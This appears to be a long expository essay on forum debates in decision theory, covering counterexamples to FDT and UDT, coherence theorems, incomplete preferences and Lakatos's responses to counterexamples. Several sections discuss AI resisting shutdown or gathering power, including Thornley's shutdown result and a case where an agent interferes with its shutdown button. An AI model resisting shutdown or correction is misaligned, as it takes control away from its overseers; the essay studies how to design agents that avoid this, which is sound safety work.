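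An FDT agent might still cooperate on the chance that the algorithms match exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares give two cooperators $1,000,000 each and two defectors $1,000 each, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player nothing. If *s* is the probability of an exact match, and the other player's move is otherwise independent, cooperating gains $1,000,000 × *s* − $1,000 on average, so any chance above one in a thousand is enough. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, *s* must be above one half. The post rejects this argument because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, and the slightest difference breaks the match. A commenter thought this took the graph too literally, arguing that people put algorithms into their models of the world because it is useful, and can draw the graph so that two similar programs share a point. That may well be how a defender should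 answer, but it leaves the designer to decide who counts as a twin, and FDT's advice depends on that decision.

Another forum post, from September 2022, argued that FDT can't be compared directly with CDT and EDT. It invented "genetic decision theory", which defines an agent as whatever has its genes. Identical twins are then one agent, so they cooperate and "outperform" CDT. The post argued that they do so only because the theory redefines who is choosing, and that FDT succeeds against its own twin for the same reason. Readers objected that genetic decision theory would lose badly to a twin with the same genes and a different way of deciding, whereas agents that run the same algorithm really do act alike. The author agreed that genes are a bad way to define an agent and said that this was the point, since performance in the twin dilemma can't show that a definition is good. Still, the readers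 had found a relevant difference, because one can test, without first adopting FDT, whether two things always choose alike.

### Why few people changed their minds

The paper by Yudkowsky and Soares still circulates as a preprint from October 2017, and the argument continues. Three new posts linking to MacAskill's critique appeared within ten days in the summer of 2026. One, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, attacked the theory and had a score of −13 on LessWrong. Another, with a score of 61, suggested treating the forums' decision theory as a theory of commitment, and argued that the dispute has lasted so long because the two camps have different projects.

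That diagnosis has considerable merit. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which an agent should use to choose its acts. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but players choose their moves by rules of thumb. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria and FDT mostly as a procedure, and thinks that CDT can account for both. Under CDT, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Demski finds this unsatisfactory because an agent that follows CDT would then choose to have a different theory guide its later decisions. He thinks the best procedure should be the one that picks the best acts. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the last instalment in one critic's long debate with a defender, also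 puts first the question of whether it can be rational to act differently from the kind of agent it is best to be.

People who think that the rational act can differ from the act the best policy prescribes already accept that rational agents sometimes end up poor, so the riches of one-boxers don't impress them. People who think that the two can't differ have already accepted leaving $1,000 in a transparent box, and accepting FDT's recommendation in Bomb means applying the same reasoning when the loss is death. Both camps mostly agree about what FDT recommends in these cases, and a reader's reaction to each case only reflects the view they already held.

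The objections to the paper had more effect. Demski called the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals a "grave difficulty", but said that CDT and EDT would eventually face it too. Demski also agreed that the paper "dropped the ball" by not defining the fair problems in which FDT is supposed to do best, and later withdrew an argument that CDT must deal with logical counterfactuals because physics is mathematics. Schwarz called the twin dilemma tricky and took back the word "insane" for FDT's advice in it, but still thought the advice wrong.

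One later counterexample did lead to a correction. It challenged a claim FDT's defenders often make, that FDT, unlike CDT, would choose itself. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes simple games in which an agent that knew what was coming would adopt UDT instead, because the version of FDT in the original FDT paper uses some information that UDT ignores. A commenter called Menotim replied that the argument might not apply to the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, mentioned in a footnote, which chooses whole policies as UDT1.1 does. The author added a note to the post saying so.

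## The claim that rational agents must maximise expected utility

CDT, EDT, UDT and FDT differ over how to calculate an act's expected utility, but they all tell an agent to maximise it. Writers on the forums often defended this assumption by arguing that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited, because it will sometimes make a series of choices that is certain to leave it worse off. They concluded that a very capable AI will maximise expected utility, since it wouldn't make such choices.

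*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) collects versions of this claim from more than a dozen papers and posts, and traces it to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. Omohundro wrote that the preferences of an agent with no such weakness "must be representable by a utility function". Yudkowsky described a large family of "coherence theorems" with a common form: if you are "not shooting yourself in the foot in sense X", then "we can view you as having coherence property Y". Many people inferred from this claim that an advanced AI would probably gather power and resources, and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

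### Circular preferences

The simplest case of exploitation is a money pump, a series of trades that drains an agent of money although it agrees to each one. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay one cent for any swap it likes. It starts with an apple, and a trader offers it three swaps:

- a cherry for its apple and one cent
- a banana for its cherry and one cent
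- an apple for its banana and one cent

The agent accepts all three and ends up with an apple again, but 3 cents poorer. After 1,000 rounds it has lost $30. No utility function fits its preferences, because the apple's utility would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's.

Avoiding circles is not enough to make an agent an expected utility maximiser. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that one can represent an agent that way if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome:

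- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- Transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance *p* of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative in both cases is Z. This holds for any Z and any *p* between 0 and 1.
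- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

The agent with the fruit violates Transitivity. Most of the later argument on the forums was about Completeness.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepted that a superintelligent AI would look like an expected utility maximiser, but argued that this tells us almost nothing about what it would do. Take any policy at all. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the agent's next action, and define

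U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the policy maximises this utility function. The same is true of a robot that only twitches, and of an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A". Nobody can exploit either of them, and neither seems to be pursuing a goal. Even the agent with the fruit counts as a maximiser if it assigns utility to whole histories of trades, since it may prefer histories in which it trades in a circle.

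A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper using the same construction pointed out a flaw. If some actions end the run early, the agent might depart from its policy once to keep scoring afterwards. To prevent this, the utility should stay at 0 after the first departure. Shah, who had assumed that the run never ends, agreed.

Shah concluded that the usual worries about maximisers are worries about agents with goals, and that the theorems don't show that an AI will have goals. Shah later added that an argument for AI risk should also work in a world that the AI can predict perfectly. In such a world the axioms about probabilities are irrelevant, and the theorem requires little more than transitive preferences. It would be odd if that alone implied that AI will take over the world. Shah thought that people might well build AI systems with goals, but regarded this as a separate argument,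 based on facts about people.

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) treats Shah's argument as sound but incomplete, arguing that there is still an important connection between the axioms and having goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence arguments can make goal-directed AI more likely without implying it. A later commenter suggested that this could happen through training. Developers usually grade an AI on the outcomes it achieves, and an AI that trades in circles scores poorly, so training would remove its preference for such trades. Another reader answered that this supplies the premise Shah had said was missing, namely that the AI cares about outcomes. That seems right, and it makes the argument that AI will be dangerous depend on how people train it.

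Shah still stood by the post a year later, but had come to think it more likely that deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, would lead to advanced AI. Shah therefore also thought it more likely that advanced AI would have goals.

One reviewer defended Yudkowsky by reading the original claim more narrowly, to mean that expected utility is the right way to model an agent that has goals. Shah's construction doesn't refute this version, though an agent with goals but incomplete preferences might.

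### Preferences with gaps

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers both pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. This isn't indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap freely in both directions. The agent never trades in a circle, so nobody can use it as a money pump.

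Wentworth compared this agent to a committee of two, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushroom, each with a veto. He argued that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, though it may need more than two members. His main real-world example was a financial market, whose traders won't spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves. How the market responds to later offers depends on which traders have become rich, so it has no single utility function even if nobody can exploit it. Wentworth also guessed that humans behave more like a committee than a single maximiser.

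Thornley's February 2023 post examined the theorems that people had cited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links four axioms to a way of representing preferences, and doesn't involve exploitation. Showing that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited requires a money pump for each axiom, and a money pump always relies on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

The complete class theorem is closer to the original claim. A policy is dominated if another policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. The theorem shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities above zero to every possible circumstance. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they must be. Thornley made a similar criticism of Omohundro for overlooking Completeness.

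Thornley argued that an agent can violate Completeness even though it always has to choose something. The test is whether slightly improving one option makes the agent prefer it. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer the first once someone adds a dollar to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and any agent that has one violates Completeness.

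Ruth Chang and Johan Gustafsson, both philosophers, had described a money pump for agents like this. Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a $1 charge, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has a gap between B and each of them. It knows in advance that it will face up to two choices:

1. Take A, or go on to the second choice.
2. Take A-minus or B.

The agent doesn't prefer A, the egg, to B, so it may turn down A and go on to the choice between B and A-minus, the egg less a dollar. It doesn't prefer B to A-minus either, so it may then take A-minus, paying a dollar for an egg it could have had for nothing. If it tosses a fair coin at each choice, this happens a quarter of the time.

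Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has turned down A, it can't take A-minus, so it takes B. It always ends up with A or B, and neither is worse than anything else it could have had.

Part of the rule's appeal is that it never forces the agent to take an option it likes less, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and must then choose between X and Y. X is worse than A, so the rule requires Y, but the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, Y is worse than A too, so an agent that looks ahead would have taken A at the start and never faced this choice.

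### Replies to Thornley

One commenter on the post called its title "just straightforwardly wrong". The commenter argued that the same reasoning would let one say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because people can dispute the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Thornley answered that the post used "coherence theorem" as earlier authors had, to mean a theorem that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The commenter preferred a looser definition that would include any proof that an agent following certain principles has a certain property. Thornley accepted that coherence theorems exist in this sense, but pointed out that they don't rescue the argument about AI.

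The commenter also doubted that many of the quoted authors had made such a strong claim, and argued that an AI that violated an axiom only in a trivial case that never came up would be just as dangerous. The point about danger is fair, but Omohundro's "must be representable" is as strong as the claim Thornley attacked. The commenter then challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful AI system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb, and Thornley replied, "Working on it."

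Other readers thought the rule was an ad hoc fix. They argued that an agent that has to remember every option it ever turned down might as well have complete preferences, and would often be simpler to build that way. They may be right about which agents people will build, but they are no longer arguing that agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited.

In his reply to Thornley on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson accepted that an agent could remember A, but thought it had no reason to care about A at the second choice, because A was gone and B wasn't better than A-minus. His 2022 book, which offers a money pump for each of the four axioms, defends this view as a general principle called Decision-Tree Separability. According to this principle, what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach.

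Given this principle, taking A-minus at the second choice is not irrational. But turning down A and then taking A-minus is an irrational sequence, and Gustafsson assumes that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. So the irrational choice must be turning down A, which means the agent is required to take A at the start. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a stronger pump, in which an agent with incomplete preferences is forced to lose.

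Gustafsson was arguing about what rationality requires, whereas the claim on the forums was a prediction about AI. A programmer can build an agent that remembers what it turned down, whether or not that agent is rational. People who accept UDT also have another reason to reject the principle, because a UDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging for the sake of a branch it can't reach. Gustafsson still held that rationality requires Completeness. Whether he is right matters for the other axioms too, because his money pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume that preferences are complete.

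### Wentworth changes his mind

Thornley noticed a weakness in Wentworth's 2019 agent. Suppose the agent has A and could trade A for B, and then B for A-plus, an improved version of A. The agent trades only for things it strictly prefers, and it doesn't strictly prefer B to A, so it refuses the first trade and never gets A-plus.

Nate Soares had made a similar objection to Wentworth. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents the two as applying different standards. Wentworth had shown only that a market doesn't lose money to a money pump, while Soares also expected competent traders to take guaranteed gains. Wentworth was persuaded but did nothing about it for over a year. The question became urgent when Thornley entered a contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI that doesn't resist shutdown. In June 2023, Wentworth and Lorell announced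 in *Why Not Subagents?* that the 2019 claim was wrong.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and must agree on every trade. They value the toppings as follows:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a trade for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a trade for pepperoni. They could agree in advance to give up these vetoes. If both trades were then offered, each would lose 1 from the trade he would have vetoed and gain 2 from the other, leaving him better off by 1.

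This could be a bad deal for David if offers of pepperoni were much more common than offers of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let chance decide which vetoes the contract removes. Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and will get one offer. With mushroom, they have a 20% chance of being offered anchovy, and with anchovy, a 40% chance of being offered pepperoni. If John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability ½, they have a 10% chance overall of moving from mushroom to anchovy and a 10% chance of moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They end up with anchovy as often as they would without the contract, but with pepperoni instead of mushroom in 10% of cases, so each gains 0.1 on average.

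Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences "strongly incomplete" if it prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. They argue that such an agent always gains by filling in its preferences, and that an agent whose preferences aren't strongly incomplete is already a utility maximiser. By this definition the pizza agent of 2019 was already a maximiser, because one can give pepperoni and mushroom the same utility without contradicting its other preferences.

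Wentworth and Lorell didn't claim to have a rigorous proof, and they listed several problems with their argument. It requires John and David to expect the same offers. It also assumes that the two plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade, although Wentworth and Lorell thought this might describe an agent whose preferences had been set by a designer or by training. They concluded that Thornley's plan for shutdown would fail unless someone found a way round the argument.

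Thornley replied in the comments that John and David lose out only because of their rule for trading. If they could see that anchovy would lead to pepperoni, they could accept anchovy and then pepperoni without filling in any preferences. If they couldn't see it, they wouldn't know what they had missed, so they would have no reason to change. Thornley agreed that a designer with foresight might want to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but only if some missed opportunities were more likely than others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that choosing B would lead to A-plus, and otherwise choosing A would lead to B-plus. An agent that chooses A with probability *p* misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever *p* is, so making it always choose A or always choose B doesn't help.

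The only argument withdrawn outright in these exchanges was a counterexample, and the claim that replaced it was narrower than the original. Wentworth and Lorell now argued that something with foresight would tend to complete an agent's preferences, which is compatible with Thornley's point that an agent can avoid exploitation without complete preferences. Thornley was still unsure whether ordinary training would complete an agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell kept looking for a theorem, and LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists a later post of theirs, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*.

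### Petersen's proofs

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalises Thornley's rule as Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable, and avoids any that was worse at an earlier point than another acceptable plan. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain through an arbitrary choice. Petersen proves that agents that follow the rule are invulnerable, even when they are uncertain what will happen. Their preferences don't need to be fully transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

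This answers the claim that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, at least for agents that can plan ahead. Petersen also considered whether many choices in a row would gradually fill in the gaps, until the agent behaved as if its preferences were complete. Petersen called this trammelling and argued that it doesn't happen if the agent has beliefs about all the choices it might face. A mule that can't compare hay with water may arbitrarily pick the hay and walk towards it. Anyone watching can then predict where it will go, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. Some trammelling can occur, but only if the agent faces options it had never thought of, and Petersen proved a limit on how much.

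A commenter who had spent some time on the proofs thought that they defined the problem away. On this reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, so all the trammelling happens at once. Whether the agent allows shutdown depends on what it actually does, and it might pick a plan that involves stopping anyone from pressing the shutdown button. Another commenter gave a case in which the agent can get from A to A-plus only through B. If someone has pressed the button in B but not in A or A-plus, an agent that wants A-plus has a reason to interfere with the button.

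Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements. But Petersen had not yet worked out formally how an agent that met all of them would behave. The first commenter ended by asking whether an agent that follows the rule could keep a visible gap in its choices if neither its abilities nor its surroundings were limited, and left the question open.

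### Shutdown in the journals

Thornley answered the challenge to describe a useful agent with incomplete preferences. His proposed agent has ordinary preferences between futures in which it shuts down at the same time, but a gap between futures in which it shuts down at different times. Suppose it earns money for its owner. An agent with complete preferences that didn't care when it shut down would have to be indifferent between earning $4 before shutting down today and earning $10 before shutting down tomorrow. It would also have to be indifferent between earning $5 before shutting down today and the same $10 option. By transitivity, it would then be indifferent between earning $4 and $5 today, which would make it useless. An agent with a gap can prefer the extra dollar today and still have no preference about when it shuts down.

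In 2024 Thornley published a result on the shutdown problem in *Philosophical Studies*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the result, which concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what other options are available, that it prefers higher chances of better lotteries, and that it plans by working backwards from its later choices. Under these conditions, the agent will prevent shutdown if it prefers what would happen if it stayed on, and cause shutdown if it prefers what would happen if it shut down. Since many agents could do more of what they want by staying on, many would resist shutdown. This is the old worry with its assumptions stated, so a designer can look for one to drop.

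*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a game between a person and a robot that tries to satisfy the person's preferences. Each of the robot's acts combines an ordinary action with a decision about whether to shut down, and the person's message covers both. One condition is that preferences about ordinary actions and preferences about shutdown shouldn't depend on each other. Two of the requirements in the paper's title conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Incomplete preferences violate Completeness, and non-Archimedean utilities, which let one consideration outweigh any amount of another, violate Continuity.

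Philosophers are also working out which principles still apply when preferences are incomplete. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025, *Analysis*) examines one of them, stochastic dominance. In its ordinary form, this principle requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of success and a better chance of reaching at least one.

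Shuo Li (2026) approaches the original argument from the other direction and questions whether maximising expected utility guarantees that an agent avoids dominated acts. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* reports Li's joint work with Jingni Yang on a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. Savage's axioms require probabilities to add up only for finitely many events at a time, so they can allow an event with a probability of ½ to consist of infinitely many pieces that each have a probability of zero. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, also uses this possibility.

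Now suppose an act would raise the agent's utility by 1 in the first piece, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on. The agent would be better off in every piece of the event. But the first *N* pieces have a total probability of zero, and the improvement in all the others is less than 1/*N*, so the expected gain is less than ½ × 1/*N*. This is true for every *N*, so the expected gain is zero, and an expected utility maximiser has no reason to choose the better act. Li linked this result to Thornley's post because together they suggest that an agent can avoid dominated acts without maximising expected utility, and can maximise expected utility while choosing a dominated act. Li called the implications for AI speculative. A machine with finite memory can distinguish only finitely many possibilities, so the result mainly affects people who rely on Savage's theorem.

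## What counts as a counterexample, and how authors respond

Wentworth withdrew his claim about markets after an argument with a colleague and a numerical example involving pizza. Defenders of FDT mostly agreed with critics that the theory recommends choosing a box with a bomb in it. The table compares the six cases, with two rows for the last.

| Claim | Who found the problem, and where | How long it took | Proof or judgement | What the author did | Correction on the original page |
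|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A UDT1 agent coordinates with its copies | Dai, in a new LessWrong post | From 2009 to February 2010 | Informal argument | Replaced the rule with UDT1.1 | It has a later note, about the theory's name |
| An agent can choose by proving what each action yields | Fallenstein, by Slepnev's account, possibly in a LessWrong comment | Eight months at most | Proof | Added the chicken rule, with Nesov | The fix is in later posts |
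| A much shorter proof gives the right counterfactual | Eisenstat, in a forum comment | One day | Proof, plus a judgement about what would have happened | A later post revived the claim with stronger axioms | The revived version has one at the top |
| CDT loses money wherever it disagrees with EDT | Diffractor, by email and in comments | Partly before publication | Sums | Demski added an assumption, then rebuilt the argument | The posted version states the assumption |
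| FDT gives the right advice | Schwarz, as a referee; MacAskill, in a LessWrong post | Two years for Bomb | Judgement | Left the preprint as it was | None |
| An agent that nobody can exploit maximises expected utility | Thornley, in a forum post | From 2007 to 2023 | Argument, later backed by Petersen's proofs | Other people defended a weaker reading | The claim has no single original page |
| Markets show that competent agents needn't have a utility function | Soares, arguing with Wentworth | Four years until the withdrawal | Example with sums | Wentworth withdrew it | The withdrawal is a new post |

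These counterexamples are of three kinds. A refutation shows that a stated claim is false, as Eisenstat's distant digit of pi did for the revived proof-length conjecture. A design failure shows that an agent doesn't do what its author built it to do. Dai wanted UDT1 to coordinate with its copies, and Slepnev wanted his agent to take the $10, but each agent could fail to do so. In a contested verdict, such as Bomb, Blackmail or Procreation, the theory does what its author intended, but some readers find the result absurd.

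In this small sample, refutations and design failures settled matters more often than verdicts did, as one would expect. Every refutation and design failure in the table led somebody to withdraw, narrow or repair something, while the verdicts against FDT changed nothing in the theory. Anyone who wanted an agent to take $10 can see that taking $5 is a failure, but a critic who thinks it mad to choose the bomb has to persuade people who have considered the same case and disagree.

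Several cases do not fit this pattern well. Troll Bridge rests on a proof, but people mainly dispute whether the agent is making a mistake when it stays off the bridge. Anyone can check that a buyer of Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes loses $0.25 on average, but Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying. McAllister argued that UDT1 had no bug even after Dai, who proposed the theory, had announced one. Verdicts also occasionally change minds. One defender of UDT came to count the version of Bomb with a selfish agent against the theory as a guide for humans.

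The comparison is also slightly circular, because people are more willing to call something a design failure once the designer agrees. If Dai had responded as McAllister did, people might now see the game with two letters as a contested verdict.

### Counterexample or misapplication

Philosophers who study how people should revise their beliefs have the same difficulty. *When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn, 2013) examines a story by Robert Stalnaker about two fair coins in two closed boxes. Two reliable witnesses report that both coins show heads. Two better witnesses then report that both show tails. Finally, the most reliable witness reports that the coin in box 1 shows heads.

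It seems natural to conclude that box 1 has heads and box 2 has tails, since the last witness said nothing about box 2. But under one proposed rule, when you learn two incompatible things in turn, you should believe what you would have believed on learning only the second. "Both show tails" is incompatible with "box 1 shows heads", so under this rule you have to discard the whole report of two tails, including the unchallenged half about box 2, and go back to believing that both coins show heads.

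Stalnaker took this to refute the rule. Pacuit and colleagues reply that the story doesn't say whether the coins and the reports are independent, and that readers supply the assumption without noticing. They build a model that states the assumption, gives the natural answer and obeys the theory's basic postulates, so they blame the way people applied the theory. But they also criticize the theory for not explaining how to apply it, since without instructions nobody can say for certain which examples are misapplications.

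McAllister defends UDT1 in the same way, by blaming an assumption that Dai added to the rule. If a theory leaves a part unspecified, as UDT1 does with its mathematical intuition and FDT does with its graph, its defenders can always blame a bad result on whoever filled in that part.

### Lakatos's categories

The philosopher Imre Lakatos sorted the possible responses to a counterexample in *Proofs and Refutations*, which first appeared as a series of articles in the 1960s. Lakatos sets the discussion in a classroom, where a teacher and some pupils consider Euler's conjecture that every polyhedron satisfies

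V − E + F = 2

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that begins by imagining the polyhedron as a hollow rubber surface, cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat on the blackboard. A pupil then produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The class can respond in several ways:

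- **Surrender.** They give up the conjecture.
- **Monster-barring.** They deny that the hollow cube is a polyhedron, and change the definition to keep it out.
- **Exception-barring.** They restrict the conjecture, either by listing exceptions ("polyhedra without cavities") or by retreating to ground that looks safe ("convex polyhedra").
- **Lemma-incorporation.** They find the step of the proof that fails and make it a condition of the theorem. Nobody can stretch the hollow cube flat after removing a face, so the theorem now covers only polyhedra for which this is possible. Sometimes every stated step survives the counterexample. Then, as Gregory Currie explains, there must be a hidden assumption, and the repair is to state it and add it to the conditions.

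The teacher in Lakatos dislikes monster-barring because you can always invent another definition. He prefers exception-barring to both monster-barring and surrender. But he points out that you can never be sure you have listed every exception, and that restricting the conjecture to safe cases may exclude others where it was true.

All four responses occur on the forums. Wentworth surrendered, as did whoever updated the post on the revived proof-length conjecture. The readers who called Procreation impossible were monster-barring. Demski was exception-barring when he limited his Dutch book to acts with a probability above zero. The teacher's worry was justified there, because AlexMennen later found another exception, agents that do things by accident, and a different commenter questioned whether the bets were independent of the act. The clearest example of lemma-incorporation is the theorem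 by Demski and colleagues that a UDT1 agent won't want to modify itself. One condition of the theorem is that no coordination problem like Dai's arises, which rules out the old bug.

Two common responses don't fit this scheme. The first is to keep the goal and change the theory, as Dai did, and as Nesov and Slepnev did when they added the chicken rule. Someone who designs agents can alter the agent, but a geometer can't alter the hollow cube to make it satisfy Euler's formula. The second is to accept the verdict, as Demski does with Bomb. A decision theorist can accept almost any recommendation if the theory is consistent, but nobody can accept that V − E + F is 4 for one polyhedron and still say that it is 2 for all of them.

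### Examples on mathematics sites

Mathematicians also work through examples in public. Martin and Pease (2013), in *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, studied 100 group theory questions from July 2010 and April 2011 on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. They judged that 78% of the questions got a reasonable answer and another 12% got a partial or helpful one. Of the responses, 34% gave specific examples for or against a conjecture, and 56% cited existing literature. In 37% of the discussions, someone pointed out an error and someone politely corrected it. There was little serious disagreement.

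In *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013), the same researchers studied Mini-Polymath 3, in which volunteers on a blog solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It took 27 people 74 minutes and 174 comments. Martin and Pease sorted the comments by their main activity:

| Activity | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Examples and counterexamples | 33% |
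| Conjectures | 20% |
| Steps and strategies of proof | 14% |
| New concepts | 10% |
| Other, including clarification and jokes | 23% |

Some of the early counterexamples were mistakes. The problem concerned a rotating line called a "windmill", and several people pictured a sail that extends from the centre on one side only. A triangle with a point in the middle contradicts what they had to prove if the line is a half-line, but not if it is a full line. Tyrrell McAllister and Mitchell Porter may have misunderstood Dai's game in a similar way, but there the readers disagreed about what sort of answer Dai wanted, which they couldn't settle by drawing an example.

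Martin and Pease thought that, with enough ingenuity, one could fit most of the examples from both sites into Lakatos's scheme, but that the right category can depend on context. They classed one MathOverflow exchange as the clarification of a definition, but noted that on its own it could also pass for a form of exception-barring. Some of the forum cases are hard to place too. Demski's condition about probabilities restricts the claim, but it is also a step in his proof, so it could count as lemma-incorporation. In *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*, Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020) later managed to code excerpts from Mini-Polymath 3 by Lakatos's scheme. They had picked the excerpts by hand, so they concluded only that the scheme describes at least some real conversations.

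We can infer little about decision theory from the success rate on MathOverflow, because the site's rules favour questions with a clear answer and its users share a large body of settled results. The people arguing about Troll Bridge, by contrast, were trying to find out what a logical counterfactual is.

Another limitation of the 37% figure is that it counts only errors that people discussed. Martin and Pease say in a footnote that they have no idea how many errors there really were. The problem is worse for the six cases here, which are known only because somebody found an error and somebody else replied. They leave out false claims that nobody challenged, so they can't show how often the forums catch mistakes, and they probably make authors look more responsive than they usually are. Measuring how often the forums catch mistakes would require checking the arguments in a random sample of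 posts. Such a sample might contain errors that nobody has noticed, since writers repeated the claim about expected utility for years before Thornley examined the theorems.

### When a defender may reject the test

Monster-barring is sometimes justified, despite its bad reputation, because some tests are worthless. If a predictor pays a million dollars to everyone except followers of one theory, the fact that those followers end up with less money is not evidence against the theory. It is hard to explain what is wrong with this test without also excusing a theory from tests it ought to pass. People argued about this at length in discussions of timeless decision theory (TDT).

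Drescher raised an early objection in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). The boxes are transparent, and an infallible predictor works out whether the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. She also works out whether some enormously distant digit of pi is zero, which the agent thinks has a 10% chance of being true. She puts in the million if exactly one of the two is true. Assuming that everyone takes the $1,000 when the other box is empty, the two ways of responding to a full box are worth:

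- leave the $1,000: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100
- take both: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

But an agent that already sees the million knows that exactly one of the two is true. It can therefore infer that the digit isn't zero if it supposes that it leaves the $1,000, and that the digit is zero if it supposes that it takes both. Yudkowsky had told Drescher that one computation depends on another if supposing an output for the second lets you infer something about the first. By that definition, the digit of pi depends on the agent's choice. The million then stays in the box whatever the agent does, so the agent takes both.

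Yudkowsky replied that this part of the theory was unfinished, and that he knew what he wanted the agent to do. He did not call the problem unfair. He suggested treating the full box as a physical effect of both the choice and the digit, so that supposing a different choice would change the box but not pi. This would require separating mathematics learned by reasoning from mathematics learned by observation. Drescher asked which kind a result printed by an automatic theorem prover would be. Yudkowsky kept looking for a rule and admitted that his best candidate looked "a bit ad-hoc".

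In the same exchange in the comments on *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Yudkowsky described a problem that he thought should stay unsolvable. An agent must pick red or green, and hears that a simulation of it, given this same information, picked the wrong colour and got shot. Whichever colour the agent picks, it will conclude that the other was better. It seems sound to set aside a test that no way of choosing could pass. Drescher's problem was different because it had an answer that he and Yudkowsky both wanted and that TDT didn't give.

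In 2012 a LessWrong user looked for fair tests that TDT fails. Yudkowsky's own paper defines a fair test as one that depends only on what an agent does and what others predict it will do, and not on what kind of agent it is. *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes two such tests. In one, Omega has simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. She put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only box B, and nothing otherwise. Box A holds $1,000. A TDT agent reasons that the simulated agent will make the same choice it does, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent works out that the simulated agent took only box B, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If box A held more money, the CDT agent could get nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

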